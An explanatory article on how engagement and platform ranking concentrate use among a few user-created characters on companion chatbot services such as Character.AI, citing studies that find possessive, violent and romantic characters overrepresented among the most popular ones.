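# How Engagement Selects User-Created Characters on Companion Chatbot Platforms

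## What character platforms are and what selection means on them

A character platform is an online service where people write chatbot personas, called characters, and publish them for others to talk to. A character can be a figure from a film or game, a celebrity, a historical person or someone the creator made up. The creator supplies anything from a few lines to several pages of text. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, plays the character in conversation with anyone who opens it.

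Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI, the best-known character platform, in 2021. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of over 20 million active users and 18 million characters in 2025. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) collects statistics showing that more than half of the platform's users were 24 or younger, and that in October 2024 the average user spent over an hour a day on it. The platform's maker is now in bankruptcy, and the pending sale covers 21 million user accounts (The News International, 2026).

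No user can look through 18 million characters. Most are almost unused, while a small share receives most of the conversations and so largely determines what users encounter.

### Character platforms and single-companion apps

On a character platform such as Character.AI, hundreds of thousands or millions of characters by different authors compete for the same users. Replika, which news coverage often groups with Character.AI, gives each user one private companion to customize. The company designs the companion, and the user has no catalog to choose from. For this reason, Wei, Zhang and Tyson left Replika out of their study of 16 services, *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*.

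Wei and colleagues ranked their platforms by monthly visits. Character.AI had more than 100 million, JanitorAI 102.8 million, SpicyChat 34.4 million, PolyBuzz 19.1 million and Talkie 4.9 million, and the smallest services had about half a million. These figures count only website visits, so they probably understate the use of platforms that people mostly use as phone apps. Chai is missing from the ranking, but *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Meta, lists it with Character.AI, Talkie and Replika among the products that attract millions of users. Meta also runs its own character platform, where people create and share characters across Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp.

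Many of these services use models that their operators have adapted to stay in character and to talk with fewer restrictions, including in sexually explicit ways. Some services label the characters they expect to produce adult content.

### How a creator makes and publishes a character

Character.AI's creation page has five boxes for text. Kieserman and colleagues recorded them along with their limits, which count letters, spaces and punctuation.

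| Field | Limit | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Name (required) | 20 | Identifies the character in chats and listings |
| Greeting (required) | 4,096 | Opens each new conversation |
| Tagline | 50 | Subtitle that helps users find the character |
| Description | 500 | Traits, history and mannerisms, as the character would put them |
| Definition | 32,000 | Backstory and detailed instructions on how to talk and act |

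A creator needs only a name and a greeting to make a character on Character.AI. According to *Character Book*, an older guide the company wrote for creators, the quick mode could produce an interesting character in under a minute. Creators can also add a picture, a voice and up to five tags. They can let the model vary the greeting from one chat to the next, and since July 2025 they have been able to write several greetings. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* describes Lorebook, a feature in beta since 2026 that lets them attach locations and world history.

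For its length, the greeting shapes the conversation more than anything else the creator writes. Lee and Joseph point out that it sets the scene for both the user, who reads it as the first message, and the model, which receives it as the start of the conversation. Before creators type anything, they see Character.AI's sample text in the empty box, a somewhat menacing example about a neighbor who knocks, says that the power is out, and will not leave.

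Kieserman and colleagues use "description" to mean everything a creator types, including the greeting. This sense is more useful than the narrower one, which covers only the 500-character description field.

Last, the creator chooses who can access the character. Only the creator can open a private character. An unlisted one doesn't appear on the creator's public page, but anyone with the link can open it. Characters are public by default, so any user can find and talk to them. A basic keyword filter checks the text the creator enters for slurs and profanity, but Kieserman and colleagues found that it works inconsistently. Each public character has a profile page that shows its interactions, the running total of messages it has exchanged with all users.

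### What the model adds

Making a character does not normally involve training a new model. For each reply, the platform assembles one long text and feeds it to a model that plays every other character as well. Nie and colleagues write the input to Meta's model as

x = [system prompt, character instructions, conversation history],

where the system prompt holds the platform's own standing instructions. The model produces a reply, the platform adds that reply and the user's next message to the history, and the cycle repeats.

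Character.AI does not publish its version of this arrangement, so Kieserman and colleagues tested it with 90 copies of one character. In 40 copies, they put the age 21 in only one field, using the tagline, greeting, description and definition for ten copies each. When asked its age, the character answered correctly 39 times and declined to answer once, so all four fields reach the model. The other 50 copies had conflicting ages in different fields, and they showed that creators do not fully control the model. No field consistently overrode the others, and the more contradictions the text contained, the more likely the character was to give an age that appeared nowhere in it.

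Most creators specify little about how their characters should behave. In the sample of about three million characters that Lee and Joseph gathered between July 2024 and January 2025, only 33% had anything in the description field and only 4% had a definition. The second figure is probably too low, because Character.AI lets creators hide definitions, and a program that reads public pages would miss the hidden ones. Still, a typical character has a name, an opening scene, and perhaps a tagline. For most characters, the creator has written nothing about how warm the character is, whether it agrees with everything, or what it does when the user wants to leave, so the model fills in these traits from its training and from what the user types.

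A famous name is a partial exception, since the model was trained on a lot of text about the figure. The creator guide of OniiChat, a smaller platform, says that a well-known name may be almost enough to define a character, whereas a character with an ordinary name like Mary depends on its greeting. By Lee and Joseph's conservative estimate, about one character in four on Character.AI belongs to the fandom of a particular book, game, show or band.

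Because the model contributes so much, the same character can behave quite differently from month to month. Character.AI offers several models, which it calls "chat styles". In April 2026 it introduced PipSqueak 2, immediately retired some older styles and moved existing chats to the newest one (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Users complained of repetitive, overwrought replies and poor memory, although no creator had rewritten anything. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes a feedback thread with 1,000 comments, nearly all hostile. By September the company had made PipSqueak 3 the starting style for new chats, according to its announcement *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* (2026), and users who prefer short replies can switch to another style.

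### Training the model is a separate process

Companies also train these models for engagement, meaning measured use such as messages sent, time spent and return visits. This training is easy to confuse with selection among characters, and Meta's report is the clearest account of the difference.

Meta's engineers started from Llama 3.1, the company's own openly released model, and produced 15 successive versions. Annotators compared two candidate replies to the same conversation and chose the more engaging one. From these choices the engineers fitted a reward model, a second network that gives a reply y to an input x a score r(x, y). They fitted it so that the probability of annotators preferring reply a to reply b is

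σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, and equal scores give one half. The engineers then trained the chat model toward replies with high scores. They also chose some of the training examples using predictions of whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. They tested eight versions on the public in week-long trials that gave the new model to randomly chosen users. Seven raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on the measure Meta calls depth.

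The model and the catalog of characters can each change while the other stays the same. Training can change how characters behave even if none of them gains or loses users. If training made the model more flattering, every character on the platform would become more flattering, including the obscure ones, so comparing popular with unpopular characters would not reveal the change.

The two processes are connected because popular characters generate more conversations, and conversations are training data. Meta limited any single character to 3% of its training conversations. That limit is fairly loose, since 34 characters could in principle fill the whole set, though other filters push toward variety. Character.AI has published no comparable detail. *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026) mentions only that the company adapts open models, for both chat and images, to the way people create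 on its platform. *Character Book* lists users' star ratings among the things that slowly influence how a character responds. If ratings still work that way, users partly shape individual characters after publication.

### The three parts of selection

Selection is the process by which some characters gain users and imitators while most are ignored. Creators supply varied characters, users and rankings favor some of them, and creators copy what succeeds.

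Characters are easy to make, and Kieserman and colleagues collected 5,761,412 of them by 337,863 creators, an average of about 17 each. Their sample began with characters on a list curated by Character.AI, so it overrepresents prolific creators. The median user in Lee and Joseph's data had made two. Creators draw on fandoms, romance novels and the kinds of characters they would like to talk to, so new characters do not vary at random as genetic mutations do.

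Users then choose only among the characters they see. A character's exposure is how often the platform shows it in lists, search results and recommendations, and the platform controls much of it. Most of the services that Wei and colleagues examined ask new users which gender of character they want to see and whether to hide adult content. The researchers suspect that the gender filter is for people who want romance. A character's success therefore reflects both users' taste and the platform's choices, and the public interaction count does not separate the two.

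Creators have a clear motive to copy popular characters. Anyone can see which characters have high counts, and some platforms pay creators for success. On Caveduck, creators earn money from public characters and can check how much each one earns. Evidence that creators do copy is harder to find. Lee and Joseph found the same plots, including toxic relationships and arranged marriages, across unrelated fandoms. Copying would produce this pattern, but romance and fan fiction used these plots long before chatbots, and creators may have drawn on those genres rather than on each other. Knowing when characters were created would help settle the question, because if copying matters, similar characters should multiply after one of them becomes a hit.

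### The question in testable form

The worry is that selection on these platforms favors romantic characters and characters that flatter users or cross boundaries. Flattery here means agreement, praise or devotion regardless of what the user says or does. Researchers call this tendency in models sycophancy. Boundary-crossing covers unwanted sexual advances, coercion, posing as a licensed professional and encouraging harm.

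The claim depends on whether such characters are more common among popular characters than among characters in general and, if they are, whether engagement is the cause.

For frequency, take a trait T and compare its share among popular characters with its share among all characters:

P(T | popular) / P(T) = P(popular | T) / P(popular).

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule, but the right-hand side is easier to interpret. If the ratio for romance is 2, a romantic character is twice as likely to become popular as the average character. A ratio of 1 means romance makes no difference.

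Estimating the ratio requires a sample of popular characters and a sample of characters in general. Kieserman and colleagues drew both from Character.AI, taking the 1,468 English-language characters with the most interactions or upvotes and 1,000 English-language characters chosen at random. Wei and colleagues took the 100 most popular characters on each platform and another 100 from its default listing. The default listing is a weaker baseline than a random sample because the platform has already chosen to display those characters.

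This test can miss selection when creators copy popular characters. If romantic characters succeed and creators write more of them, the share of romance among all characters rises toward its share among the popular ones. The ratio of the two shares then moves toward 1, even though engagement has changed the whole catalog. A ratio near 1 on a single date is therefore weak evidence that selection has not occurred.

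A high ratio does not establish cause either. Romantic characters might have been on the platform longer and so collected more messages, their creators might have more followers, or the platform might show them more often. Interactions also count messages rather than users, so a character with a few devoted users can outrank one that many people try briefly, and a trait that lengthens conversations will look popular even if it attracts nobody new. An experiment that varies only the trait and assigns users at random can rule out most of these explanations.

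Researchers also have to look for different traits in different places. Romance is often visible in what the creator wrote, so they can measure it across catalogs of millions of characters. Flattery and boundary-crossing mostly appear in the conversation, which the model and the user also help write. Kieserman and colleagues note that the text they analyzed records how creators want their characters to behave, and that the characters may behave differently.

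## How a few characters come to receive most of the conversations

Lee and Joseph collected data on 3,023,955 Character.AI characters between July 2024 and January 2025. About 48,000 of them, or 1.6%, accounted for more than 80% of all interactions. The median character had 373 interactions and one like. On average, characters in the top 1.6% had roughly 250 times as many interactions as the rest.

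The exact percentage depends on how the researchers built their sample. Their program started with the creators whose characters appeared on the front page, then followed the accounts those creators followed until it had visited more than two-thirds of the users it had found. It took at most five randomly chosen characters from each creator. Starting at the front page favors well-known creators, while the limit of five leaves out most of the work of anyone who has made hundreds of characters. The sample also excludes private characters, which have one user each and would probably make use look even more concentrated.

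The ten most-used characters in the sample had 2.6 billion interactions between them.

| Character | Interactions | Origin | How the greeting begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaramouche | 457 million | *Genshin Impact* (game) | A taunt as the user approaches |
| Sukuna | 333 million | *Jujutsu Kaisen* (manga and anime) | An order to bow down |
| Levi Ackerman | 286 million | *Attack on Titan* (manga and anime) | The user wakes in a soldier's room |
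| Alice the Bully | 259 million | Original | Alice bumps into the user on purpose |
| Ghost | 235 million | *Call of Duty* (game) | A soldier gives his callsign |
| Katsuki Bakugo | 234 million | *My Hero Academia* (manga and anime) | A boast, then a rude question |
| Billionaire CEO | 215 million | Original | The user walks through a busy city, not looking ahead |
| Isekai narrator | 210 million | Original | The user arrives in a dark, unknown space |
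| Psychologist | 197 million | Original | A question about what brings the user here |
| Itoshi Rin | 182 million | *Blue Lock* (manga and anime) | The user and Rin are already dating |

Six of the ten are figures millions of people knew before anyone made chatbots of them. The Isekai narrator runs a whole story instead of playing one person. Isekai is a genre of Japanese fiction in which the hero lands in another world.

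These are the top ten in the sample, but not necessarily on the site. In data from April to August 2025, Kieserman and colleagues found a teacher and sorcerer from *Jujutsu Kaisen* with 841.7 million interactions, nearly twice Scaramouche's total. That character's count may have grown quickly between the two studies, or the limit of five per creator may have kept it out of the earlier one.

Kieserman and colleagues also found a wide gap in engagement between characters by the same creators. Character.AI used to publish a site-map, a list of character pages it curated. The researchers retrieved 784,137 characters from it and then collected the other public characters by the same creators. Characters on the list had a median of 20,230 interactions and 22 likes, while the others had a median of 469 interactions and one like. Because the two groups largely share their creators, the creators'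 fame alone does not explain the gap.

Being on the list may have brought the interactions, or the company may have listed characters that were already doing well. It has not explained how it chose them. Popularity cannot have been its only criterion, since the researchers noticed that popular characters based on Elon Musk and Harry Potter were missing.

### What interactions and likes measure

Researchers disagree about what Character.AI's public counter measures. Lee and Joseph treat it as a number of chats, while Kieserman and colleagues treat it as a number of messages. Messages seem more plausible. The sorcerer's 841.7 million interactions come to about 42 for each of the platform's roughly 20 million monthly users. That would be a high average for separate chats with one character, but a single long conversation can exceed 42 messages.

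Whether a platform counts messages or chats matters most for the least-used characters. A character with 373 separate chats would have a modest audience. But one creator trying out a new character can exchange 373 messages in a few evenings, so the typical character may have hardly any audience beyond its author. Wei and colleagues found that some sites display message counts, some display chat counts and some display both, which makes comparisons across platforms even harder.

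A user can give a character only one like, which Kieserman and colleagues call an upvote, but someone who talks to it every day for a year can add thousands of interactions. The researchers suggest that likes may indicate enjoyment, while interactions show how heavily people use a character. Across their 5.76 million characters, the correlation between the two was 0.72, on a scale where 1 means they rise together in a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relation. Because the counts are so uneven, a few characters with very high counts can strongly influence this figure.

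The study's 1,468 popular characters come from two top-1,000 lists, one ranked by interactions and the other by likes. The lists shared 532 characters, so nearly half of each list was missing from the other.

Some characters get far more interactions per like than others. A school bully whom the user must work with on a class project had 35 million interactions but only 2,491 likes, or one like for every 14,000 interactions. A version of Sukuna, in a story that opens after he has destroyed the user's village, had 5.4 million interactions and 14,075 likes, or one for every 381. A small number of people may talk to the bully at great length, or many people may use him without pressing the like button. The totals fit either explanation. The choice of measure also affects the ranking, since the bully would be far above this Sukuna in a list sorted by interactions but below him in one sorted by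 likes.

### Where users come across characters

People have to find a character before its conversation count can grow. The platform decides which characters appear on a front page or default list, which reaches people who have no particular character in mind. People who already know what they want, such as Ghost from *Call of Duty*, can use search. They may still have to choose among many versions, and the public counters show which one others have used most.

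Platforms let users narrow these lists, so two people on the same site can see quite different selections of characters. Since August 2025, people using Character.AI's mobile app have been able to filter searches by language, by tag and by the creators they follow, TechIssuesToday reported. On JanitorAI, which has more than 1.4 million public characters, users can block tags to hide characters with those tags from their search results and trending lists, according to its *FAQ*.

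A new character gets a better start if its creator already has followers. Lee and Joseph found that follows are nearly as concentrated as use. About 33,000 users, 2.6% of those in their sample, received more than 80% of all follows, while the median user had four followers.

Character.AI added another route on August 4, 2025, when it launched Feed, a scrolling page in its mobile app that mixes characters with scenes, short videos and other posts by users (PYMNTS, *Character.AI Launches Interactive User Social Feed*). Creators can post a short chat excerpt to show a character's personality, or a card that advertises the character (Neowin, *Character.AI's mobile app is getting a social feed*). Unlike a name and a picture, an excerpt lets the creator advertise a character with the most striking few lines of a conversation that may otherwise be dull.

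Users also find characters through channels the platforms do not control. Young people share characters they have made and funny conversations on TikTok, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use Character.AI. Creators also post their characters on Tumblr, where fan communities gather. Lee and Joseph mention an independent website where people can search Character.AI's characters by tag. A popular video can send thousands of users to a character the platform has never promoted, and their conversations add to its counter just as they would if the platform had promoted it.

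### What platforms have disclosed about ranking

Character.AI said in a 2025 job advertisement, *Software Engineer, Applied ML (Discovery, Recommendation & Search)*, that machine learning runs its recommendations, ranking and search, but it did not say what the system favors. An older advertisement for similar work, *Staff Software Engineer*, was online by July 2024. It said the new employee would learn from the company's growth and data science teams what "levers" it had to improve engagement and user experience. The job also required experience with A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Engagement was evidently one of the goals. It is not public whether engagement meant messages, time, return visits or something else, or how much weight it had against likes or safety.

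The other large platforms are no more open about how they rank characters. JanitorAI's *FAQ* mentions a trending list but doesn't explain how a character gets onto it. Talkie and Chai do not appear to have published a ranking rule either.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai used signals from users' behavior to score possible replies and discard the low-scoring ones before anyone saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. The system chose among replies within a conversation but did not choose which characters users saw.

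Smaller services can be more explicit about ranking by popularity. CharSnap, another character platform, lists creators by total chat interactions by default, so those who already have the most chats appear first and get more visitors.

The most detailed public account comes from AI Dungeon, a service on which users publish scenarios for text adventures that a language model then narrates. It is a neighbor of the character platforms and not one of them, but it has had the same problem to solve. At first the company ranked its trending list by the number of times people had opened each scenario. That let spam and clickbait take over the page, according to AI Dungeon's *How does the Trending category work?*. By 2024 the company was ranking by the total number of actions, meaning entries in the story by players or the model, as AI Dungeon explained in an earlier version of the guide. Since December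 2025 it has given equal weight to three measures:

- the number of different days in a week on which a player returns to the scenario;
- the average time each player spends in it;
- the share of players who reach a set number of actions, usually about 40.

The company also lowers the score of a scenario with very few players, so that one devoted person cannot push it to the top. It gives new scenarios a slight advantage.

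Counting openings rewards an enticing title and picture, regardless of what follows. Counting total actions rewards both long play and a large audience. The newer rule uses averages and shares, which mostly removes the advantage of a large existing audience. It also makes the list depend more directly on how long people play a scenario and how often they return. AI Dungeon presents this as a measure of genuine enjoyment, and it is surely a better one than clicks, but people also return out of habit or because they find it hard to stop.

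European law may eventually force more disclosure. Article 27(1) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions (Reviglio and Fabbri, 2024). In September 2025, it was unclear whether this rule applied to companion chatbots. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) described services such as Character.AI as being in a regulatory grey zone.

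### How an early lead can outweigh appeal

A small calculation shows why the ranking rule matters so much. The numbers are illustrative and describe no actual platform. Suppose a platform has only two characters, A with 100 past interactions and B with 50, and it divides views between them according to past interactions n raised to a power a:

A's share of views = n_A^a / (n_A^a + n_B^a).

When the power a is 1, A gets 100/150 of the views, or 67%, and B gets 33%. When a is 2, the views are split in proportion to 100² = 10,000 and 50² = 2,500, so A gets 80% and B gets 20%. The larger the power, the more the platform exaggerates an existing lead.

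Now suppose B is the more appealing character. Of the people who see A, 20% start talking to it. Of those who see B, 30% do. Each of them adds one interaction. If the platform hands out 1,000 views before it updates the shares, the expected results are:

| | A, a = 1 | B, a = 1 | A, a = 2 | B, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 667 | 333 | 800 | 200 |
| New interactions | 133 | 100 | 160 | 60 |
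| New total | 233 | 150 | 260 | 110 |

A started with twice as many interactions as B. When a = 1, that lead shrinks to about 1.6 times. In that case, if the platform keeps updating the shares as counts grow, B catches up when each has about 400 interactions. When a = 2, the lead grows to 2.4 times, even though people who see both would more often choose to talk to B. The process doesn't correct this, because B gets too few views for its greater appeal to close the gap.

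In general, B closes the gap only if its appeal is greater than A's by a factor of more than

(n_A / n_B)^(a − 1).

When a = 1, the factor is 1, so B will eventually overtake A if it is at all more appealing. When a = 2, B has to be more than twice as appealing to recover from a twofold deficit, and more than ten times as appealing to recover from a tenfold one. A's early lead could have come from an afternoon on the front page, a TikTok video or a creator who already had followers.

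Luck matters even when a = 1 and neither character is better. Suppose both start with a single interaction, and each new interaction goes to one of them with a probability equal to its current share. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. A's share eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. An observer who arrived late and found A with 90% of the interactions would probably look for something special about A, even though its lead came from chance.

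In real catalogs, users also search for characters by name, outside links bring visitors regardless of ranking, and a platform can favor recent use over old totals. Nobody outside Character.AI can say what value of a, if any, would describe its catalog. The value can't be inferred from the observed concentration alone, because large differences in appeal would also produce it. Many people want to talk to Levi Ackerman for reasons unrelated to a recommendation system. To separate the effect of ranking from that of appeal, a platform would have to show comparable characters to randomly chosen users equally often and see which ones they talked to. Character.AI runs A/B tests and could have done this, but it has published no such result.

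AI Dungeon's guide tells creators that getting onto the trending list takes a lot of luck, because even a very good scenario needs people to try it first.

### What creators gain from a popular character

For most creators on Character.AI, the reward is an audience. The platform doesn't pay them directly, according to Chatbot Manager's *What Character AI Users Really Want* (2025), though this is fairly thin evidence because it comes from a blog's summary of user requests. Caveduck does pay creators, which gives them a more obvious reason to watch their engagement numbers.

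The ten most-followed creators in Lee and Joseph's data each had between 135,000 and 350,000 followers and had made between 100 and 700 characters. Each creator's characters had drawn between 216 million and almost one billion interactions in total. Each creator therefore averaged at least about 309,000 interactions per character (216 million divided by 700), more than 800 times the median for the whole sample. A single very popular character can raise such an average, so a high average does not mean that all of a creator's characters are popular.

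Some creators try to use this attention outside the catalog. Lee and Joseph found characters that were not really meant for conversation. Their creators had used the greeting to ask followers for requests or to advertise accounts on other social media. The researchers took this as a sign that Character.AI gave creators no better way to reach their audience. They finished collecting data about seven months before Feed appeared, and Feed may since have replaced some of these announcements.

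Luck also gives creators a reason to publish many characters. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each new character had an independent 1.6% chance of joining the most-used group. Someone who made two characters, the median in Lee and Joseph's sample, would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one into that group. Someone who made 100 would have about an 80% chance, even with no more talent. Prolific creators have advantages, including followers and practice, but some of their success is what we would expect from the number of attempts alone.

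### Whether creators copy successful characters

There is no direct evidence that creators copy popular characters. Neither Lee and Joseph nor Kieserman and colleagues tested whether one creator had taken an idea from another. Similar plots recur across fandoms, but this does not establish whether creators copied them.

Creators can produce similar characters without copying each other. When they ask followers for requests, followers may well ask for more of what they already enjoy. Platforms also give creators advice. AI Dungeon's guide recommends a start that hooks the player immediately, a larger plot that continues after the first goal, and an emotional connection, because the longest stories are the ones players feel personally attached to. Creators who followed this advice would make characters that were more alike and more engaging.

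Many creators also seem not to be chasing popularity. Kieserman and colleagues found that 57% of characters in their random sample came from an existing fandom, compared with 39% of the most popular characters. If most creators were imitating the most popular characters, they would write more original characters than they do. A creator with two characters and four followers may just want to talk to a favorite figure from a game. Any imitation is more likely to come from the small group of prolific creators, who have an audience to keep.

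Some Reddit users complained that certain kinds of character were everywhere while their own interests were poorly covered. One history lover had not found a good character for role-play set in the Victorian era. The reason may be that creators crowd into proven themes, or that there is little interest in the era.

A burst of similar characters after a hit would not by itself prove copying, because a new season of an anime series can prompt creators to make both the hit and the lookalikes in the same month. Researchers would have to compare themes that had a hit with similar themes that did not, and check whether the later characters reuse details that the hit's creator invented.

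## Whether popular characters are more romantic, possessive or violent

In the most direct comparison so far, Kieserman and colleagues found that possessive and violent characters were about twice as common among Character.AI's most popular characters as in a random sample. Romantic characters were also more common among the popular characters, but by a smaller margin, because about half of the random sample was romantic too.

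### How the researchers compared the two groups

The popular group contained 1,468 English-language characters, with a median of 28.8 million interactions. For the other group, Kieserman and colleagues drew 3,392 characters at random from the 5.76 million they had collected between April and August 2025. They dropped 65 that had become inactive and kept the first 1,000 in English. The median character in this group had 796 interactions.

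Team members labeled the descriptions by hand. To check how consistently they applied the labels, they calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.82 across the labels, which is high. Coders easily recognized unhealthy attachment from words like "jealous" and "obsessive", but had more trouble agreeing about power imbalance.

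Some of the labels cover more than their names suggest. A character labeled intimate can be the user's husband or someone with a secret crush. Power imbalance can come from money, social rank or physical strength, and it usually favors the character. Violence includes slapping the user, insults, a career as a serial killer and a promise to kill on the user's behalf. The researchers say the language was not very graphic.

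| Trait in the description | Popular (1,468) | Random (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship | 63% | 51% |
| Power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violent or abusive | 22% | 12% |
| Organized crime | 8% | 3% |
| School setting | 20% | 14% |
| High-stakes situation, such as a kidnapping | 10% | 10% |
| Existing fandom | 39% | 57% |

The fandom figures come from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, not the human coders. When the researchers checked 149 characters, the model had correctly classified 92% of those that belonged to a fandom and all of those that did not.

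A single character can have several of these traits. For example, a jealous mafia boss who is married to the user would count as intimate, unhealthily attached, violent and part of organized crime. Because the rows include some of the same characters, adding or multiplying their effects would be wrong.

### How much a trait changes the odds of reaching the top

The odds of a trait are the share of characters that have it divided by the share that do not. Dividing the odds among popular characters by the odds in the random sample gives the odds ratio:

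- Intimate relationship: (63/37) / (51/49) = 1.70 / 1.04 = 1.6
- Power imbalance: (26/74) / (16/84) = 0.35 / 0.19 = 1.8
- Unhealthy attachment: (18/82) / (9/91) = 0.220 / 0.099 = 2.2
- Violent or abusive: (22/78) / (12/88) = 0.282 / 0.136 = 2.1
- Existing fandom: (39/61) / (57/43) = 0.64 / 1.33 = 0.5

Organized crime has the highest ratio, 2.8, but the estimate is rough because only about 30 characters in the random sample had that trait. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval for unhealthy attachment is about 1.7 to 2.9. The intervals for all five traits in the list exclude 1, so the differences are unlikely to come from chance in sampling.

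These ratios also estimate something easier to picture, namely how many times likelier a character with the trait is to reach the top than a character without it. By Bayes' rule,

P(top | T) / P(top | not T) = [P(T | top) / P(not T | top)] / [P(T) / P(not T)].

The right-hand side is the odds ratio if the comparison group represents all characters. Medical researchers use the same method when they compare people who have a disease with a random sample of the whole population. *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies* (Kerr, Greenland and colleagues, 2023) explains that with such a sample, the odds ratio estimates the ratio of risks.

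When researchers compare sick people only with healthy people, the odds ratio exaggerates the ratio of risks, especially if the disease is common. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 22.5% of people fall ill and the odds ratio is 2.43, although the risk only doubles. Popular characters on Character.AI are far rarer, at about one in 3,900 of those collected, so including them in the comparison group or excluding them makes almost no difference.

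In a hypothetical pool of one million characters, 90,000 are possessive and 250 reach the top (roughly the study's rate). If 18% of those 250 are possessive, then 45 of the 90,000 possessive characters reach the top, or one in 2,000, compared with 205 of the 910,000 others, or about one in 4,400. Possessive characters are therefore about 2.2 times as likely to reach the top, but the chance is tiny for both groups. One character in the random sample was flirtatious, murderous and in love with the user, and it had 89 interactions and one like.

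For romance, the odds ratio is 1.6, while the simple ratio of the two shares, 63% to 51%, is 1.2. The odds ratio is larger because it compares romantic characters with characters that have no clear romance. The simple ratio compares them with the average character, and since half of all characters are romantic, that average already includes much of romance's advantage.

### Why original characters do better than famous ones

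Fandom characters can have a poor success rate and still include a few enormous successes. This could reconcile the fandom ratio with Lee and Joseph's data, where six of the ten most-used characters came from games, manga or anime. Thousands of creators may write their own version of the same anime hero, and users who search for the hero will mostly pick one or two versions. The rest count as fandom characters that failed. An original billionaire or school bully has no official name to search for, so similar characters are less likely to appear together in search results.

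The gap may also be partly an artifact, because the curated list behind the sample lacked popular Harry Potter characters. Lee and Joseph rank Harry Potter among the 15 fandoms with the most interactions. Omitting these characters would lower the fandom share of the popular group much more than that of the random group, because there are so few places at the top.

### What creators write before selection acts

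If romance made no difference to popularity, about 51% of the top characters would still be romantic. The actual figure is 63%, so selection can directly account for only about 12 percentage points. Most of the romance among top characters reflects what creators like to write. Possessive characters, by contrast, are twice as common among the top characters as in the random sample.

Romance's popularity probably does not fully explain the extra possessiveness. Kieserman and colleagues did not publish the overlap between the two labels, but they describe unhealthy attachment as often occurring within an intimate relationship. If every possessive character were also romantic, 29% of popular romantic characters would be possessive (18/63), compared with 18% of ordinary romantic ones (9/51). On that assumption, possessive characters would have an advantage even over other romantic characters.

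Lee and Joseph removed the names from about 1.8 million English greetings and used software to group those with similar content. First encounters with strangers, secret crushes at school, mafia romance and arranged marriage were among the themes with the most interactions, though no theme accounted for more than a few percent of the total. The exact shares are uncertain because human readers choosing among four themes or "none" picked the software's theme 69% of the time. The researchers also left out greetings longer than 500 letters, about 15% of all greetings, because these tended to mix several plots.

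The school romances are mostly innocent, with two shy people who cannot admit that they like each other. In the arranged marriages, the husband is often a prince or a mafia boss, and only one partner is happy with the match. Other greetings are about trouble with an existing boyfriend or husband. Some of these men are supportive, while the worst cheat on the user, pick fights and become aggressive. One recurring boyfriend would rather play video games than talk to the user. In many of these stories, the user has to win over a man who withholds affection.

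Many popular themes have little to do with romance. Users argue with siblings, talk to a therapist, drink potions that change their sex, or adopt people who are half cat. Other greetings let the user come out as transgender or be comforted by a partner during an autistic meltdown.

Lee and Joseph ranked the themes by interactions, so their list shows what people use but not what selection favors. Mafia romance might rank high because each mafia character attracts unusually many interactions or because creators have made many such characters. Kieserman and colleagues found organized crime in 8% of popular characters and 3% of random ones, which suggests that mafia characters have an advantage.

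### Who has the power in a greeting

Lee and Joseph also examined how greetings describe the user. Their software looked for phrases that follow forms of "to be", so that "you are a new student" describes the user and "he is cold" describes someone else. Greetings typically described the user as a friend, a new student or alone, while they more often described the other people in the scene as bullies, rude or cold. Greetings that indicated the user's sex usually did so by saying that the user was pregnant.

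To check this result, two graduate students who did not know the purpose of the task each read 300 randomly chosen greetings. They judged the user less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of cases and more powerful in 16.8%. In about 40%, they saw no difference or could not tell. They also judged the user more feminine than the other characters in 33.3% of cases and less feminine in 9.7%.

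These percentages are much higher than the 16% of random characters in which Kieserman and colleagues found a power imbalance. Lee and Joseph's readers compared the user with everyone else in the scene, so a user playing a new student could count as less powerful than a confident classmate, whereas Kieserman and colleagues looked for a definite inequality in the relationship, such as that between an employee and a boss.

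Lee and Joseph drew their greetings at random, so the user's weak position is a feature of the whole catalog. Selection by engagement appears to strengthen it. Power imbalance appears in 26% of popular characters, compared with 16% of random ones. Among characters whose gender is stated, 87% of popular ones include at least one man, compared with 79% of random ones.

### Other explanations for the gap

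Popular characters may simply have fuller descriptions. Their descriptions include gender more often than those of random characters (88% against 76%), as well as age (23% against 16%) and ethnicity (16% against 10%). A longer description has more room for traits such as jealousy or a violent temper, which coders can then label.

This could explain part of the romance gap in particular. Kieserman and colleagues put characters whose relationship with the user was unclear into a "general" category, which contained 43% of the random sample but only 32% of the popular group. Clearly non-intimate characters, such as parents and siblings, made up 6% of the random sample and 5% of the popular group. Popular characters are therefore more often romantic mainly because fewer of them are ambiguous. The researchers suspect that some of the ambiguous characters were meant for romance. In one example,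 the user shares a home with roommates who are described only by their sexuality.

Longer descriptions are a weaker explanation for violence and possessiveness. If extra text made every kind of drama more common, kidnappings and other high-stakes situations should also have been more common among popular characters, but they appeared in 10% of both groups. Comparing popular and ordinary characters with descriptions of similar length would be a better test.

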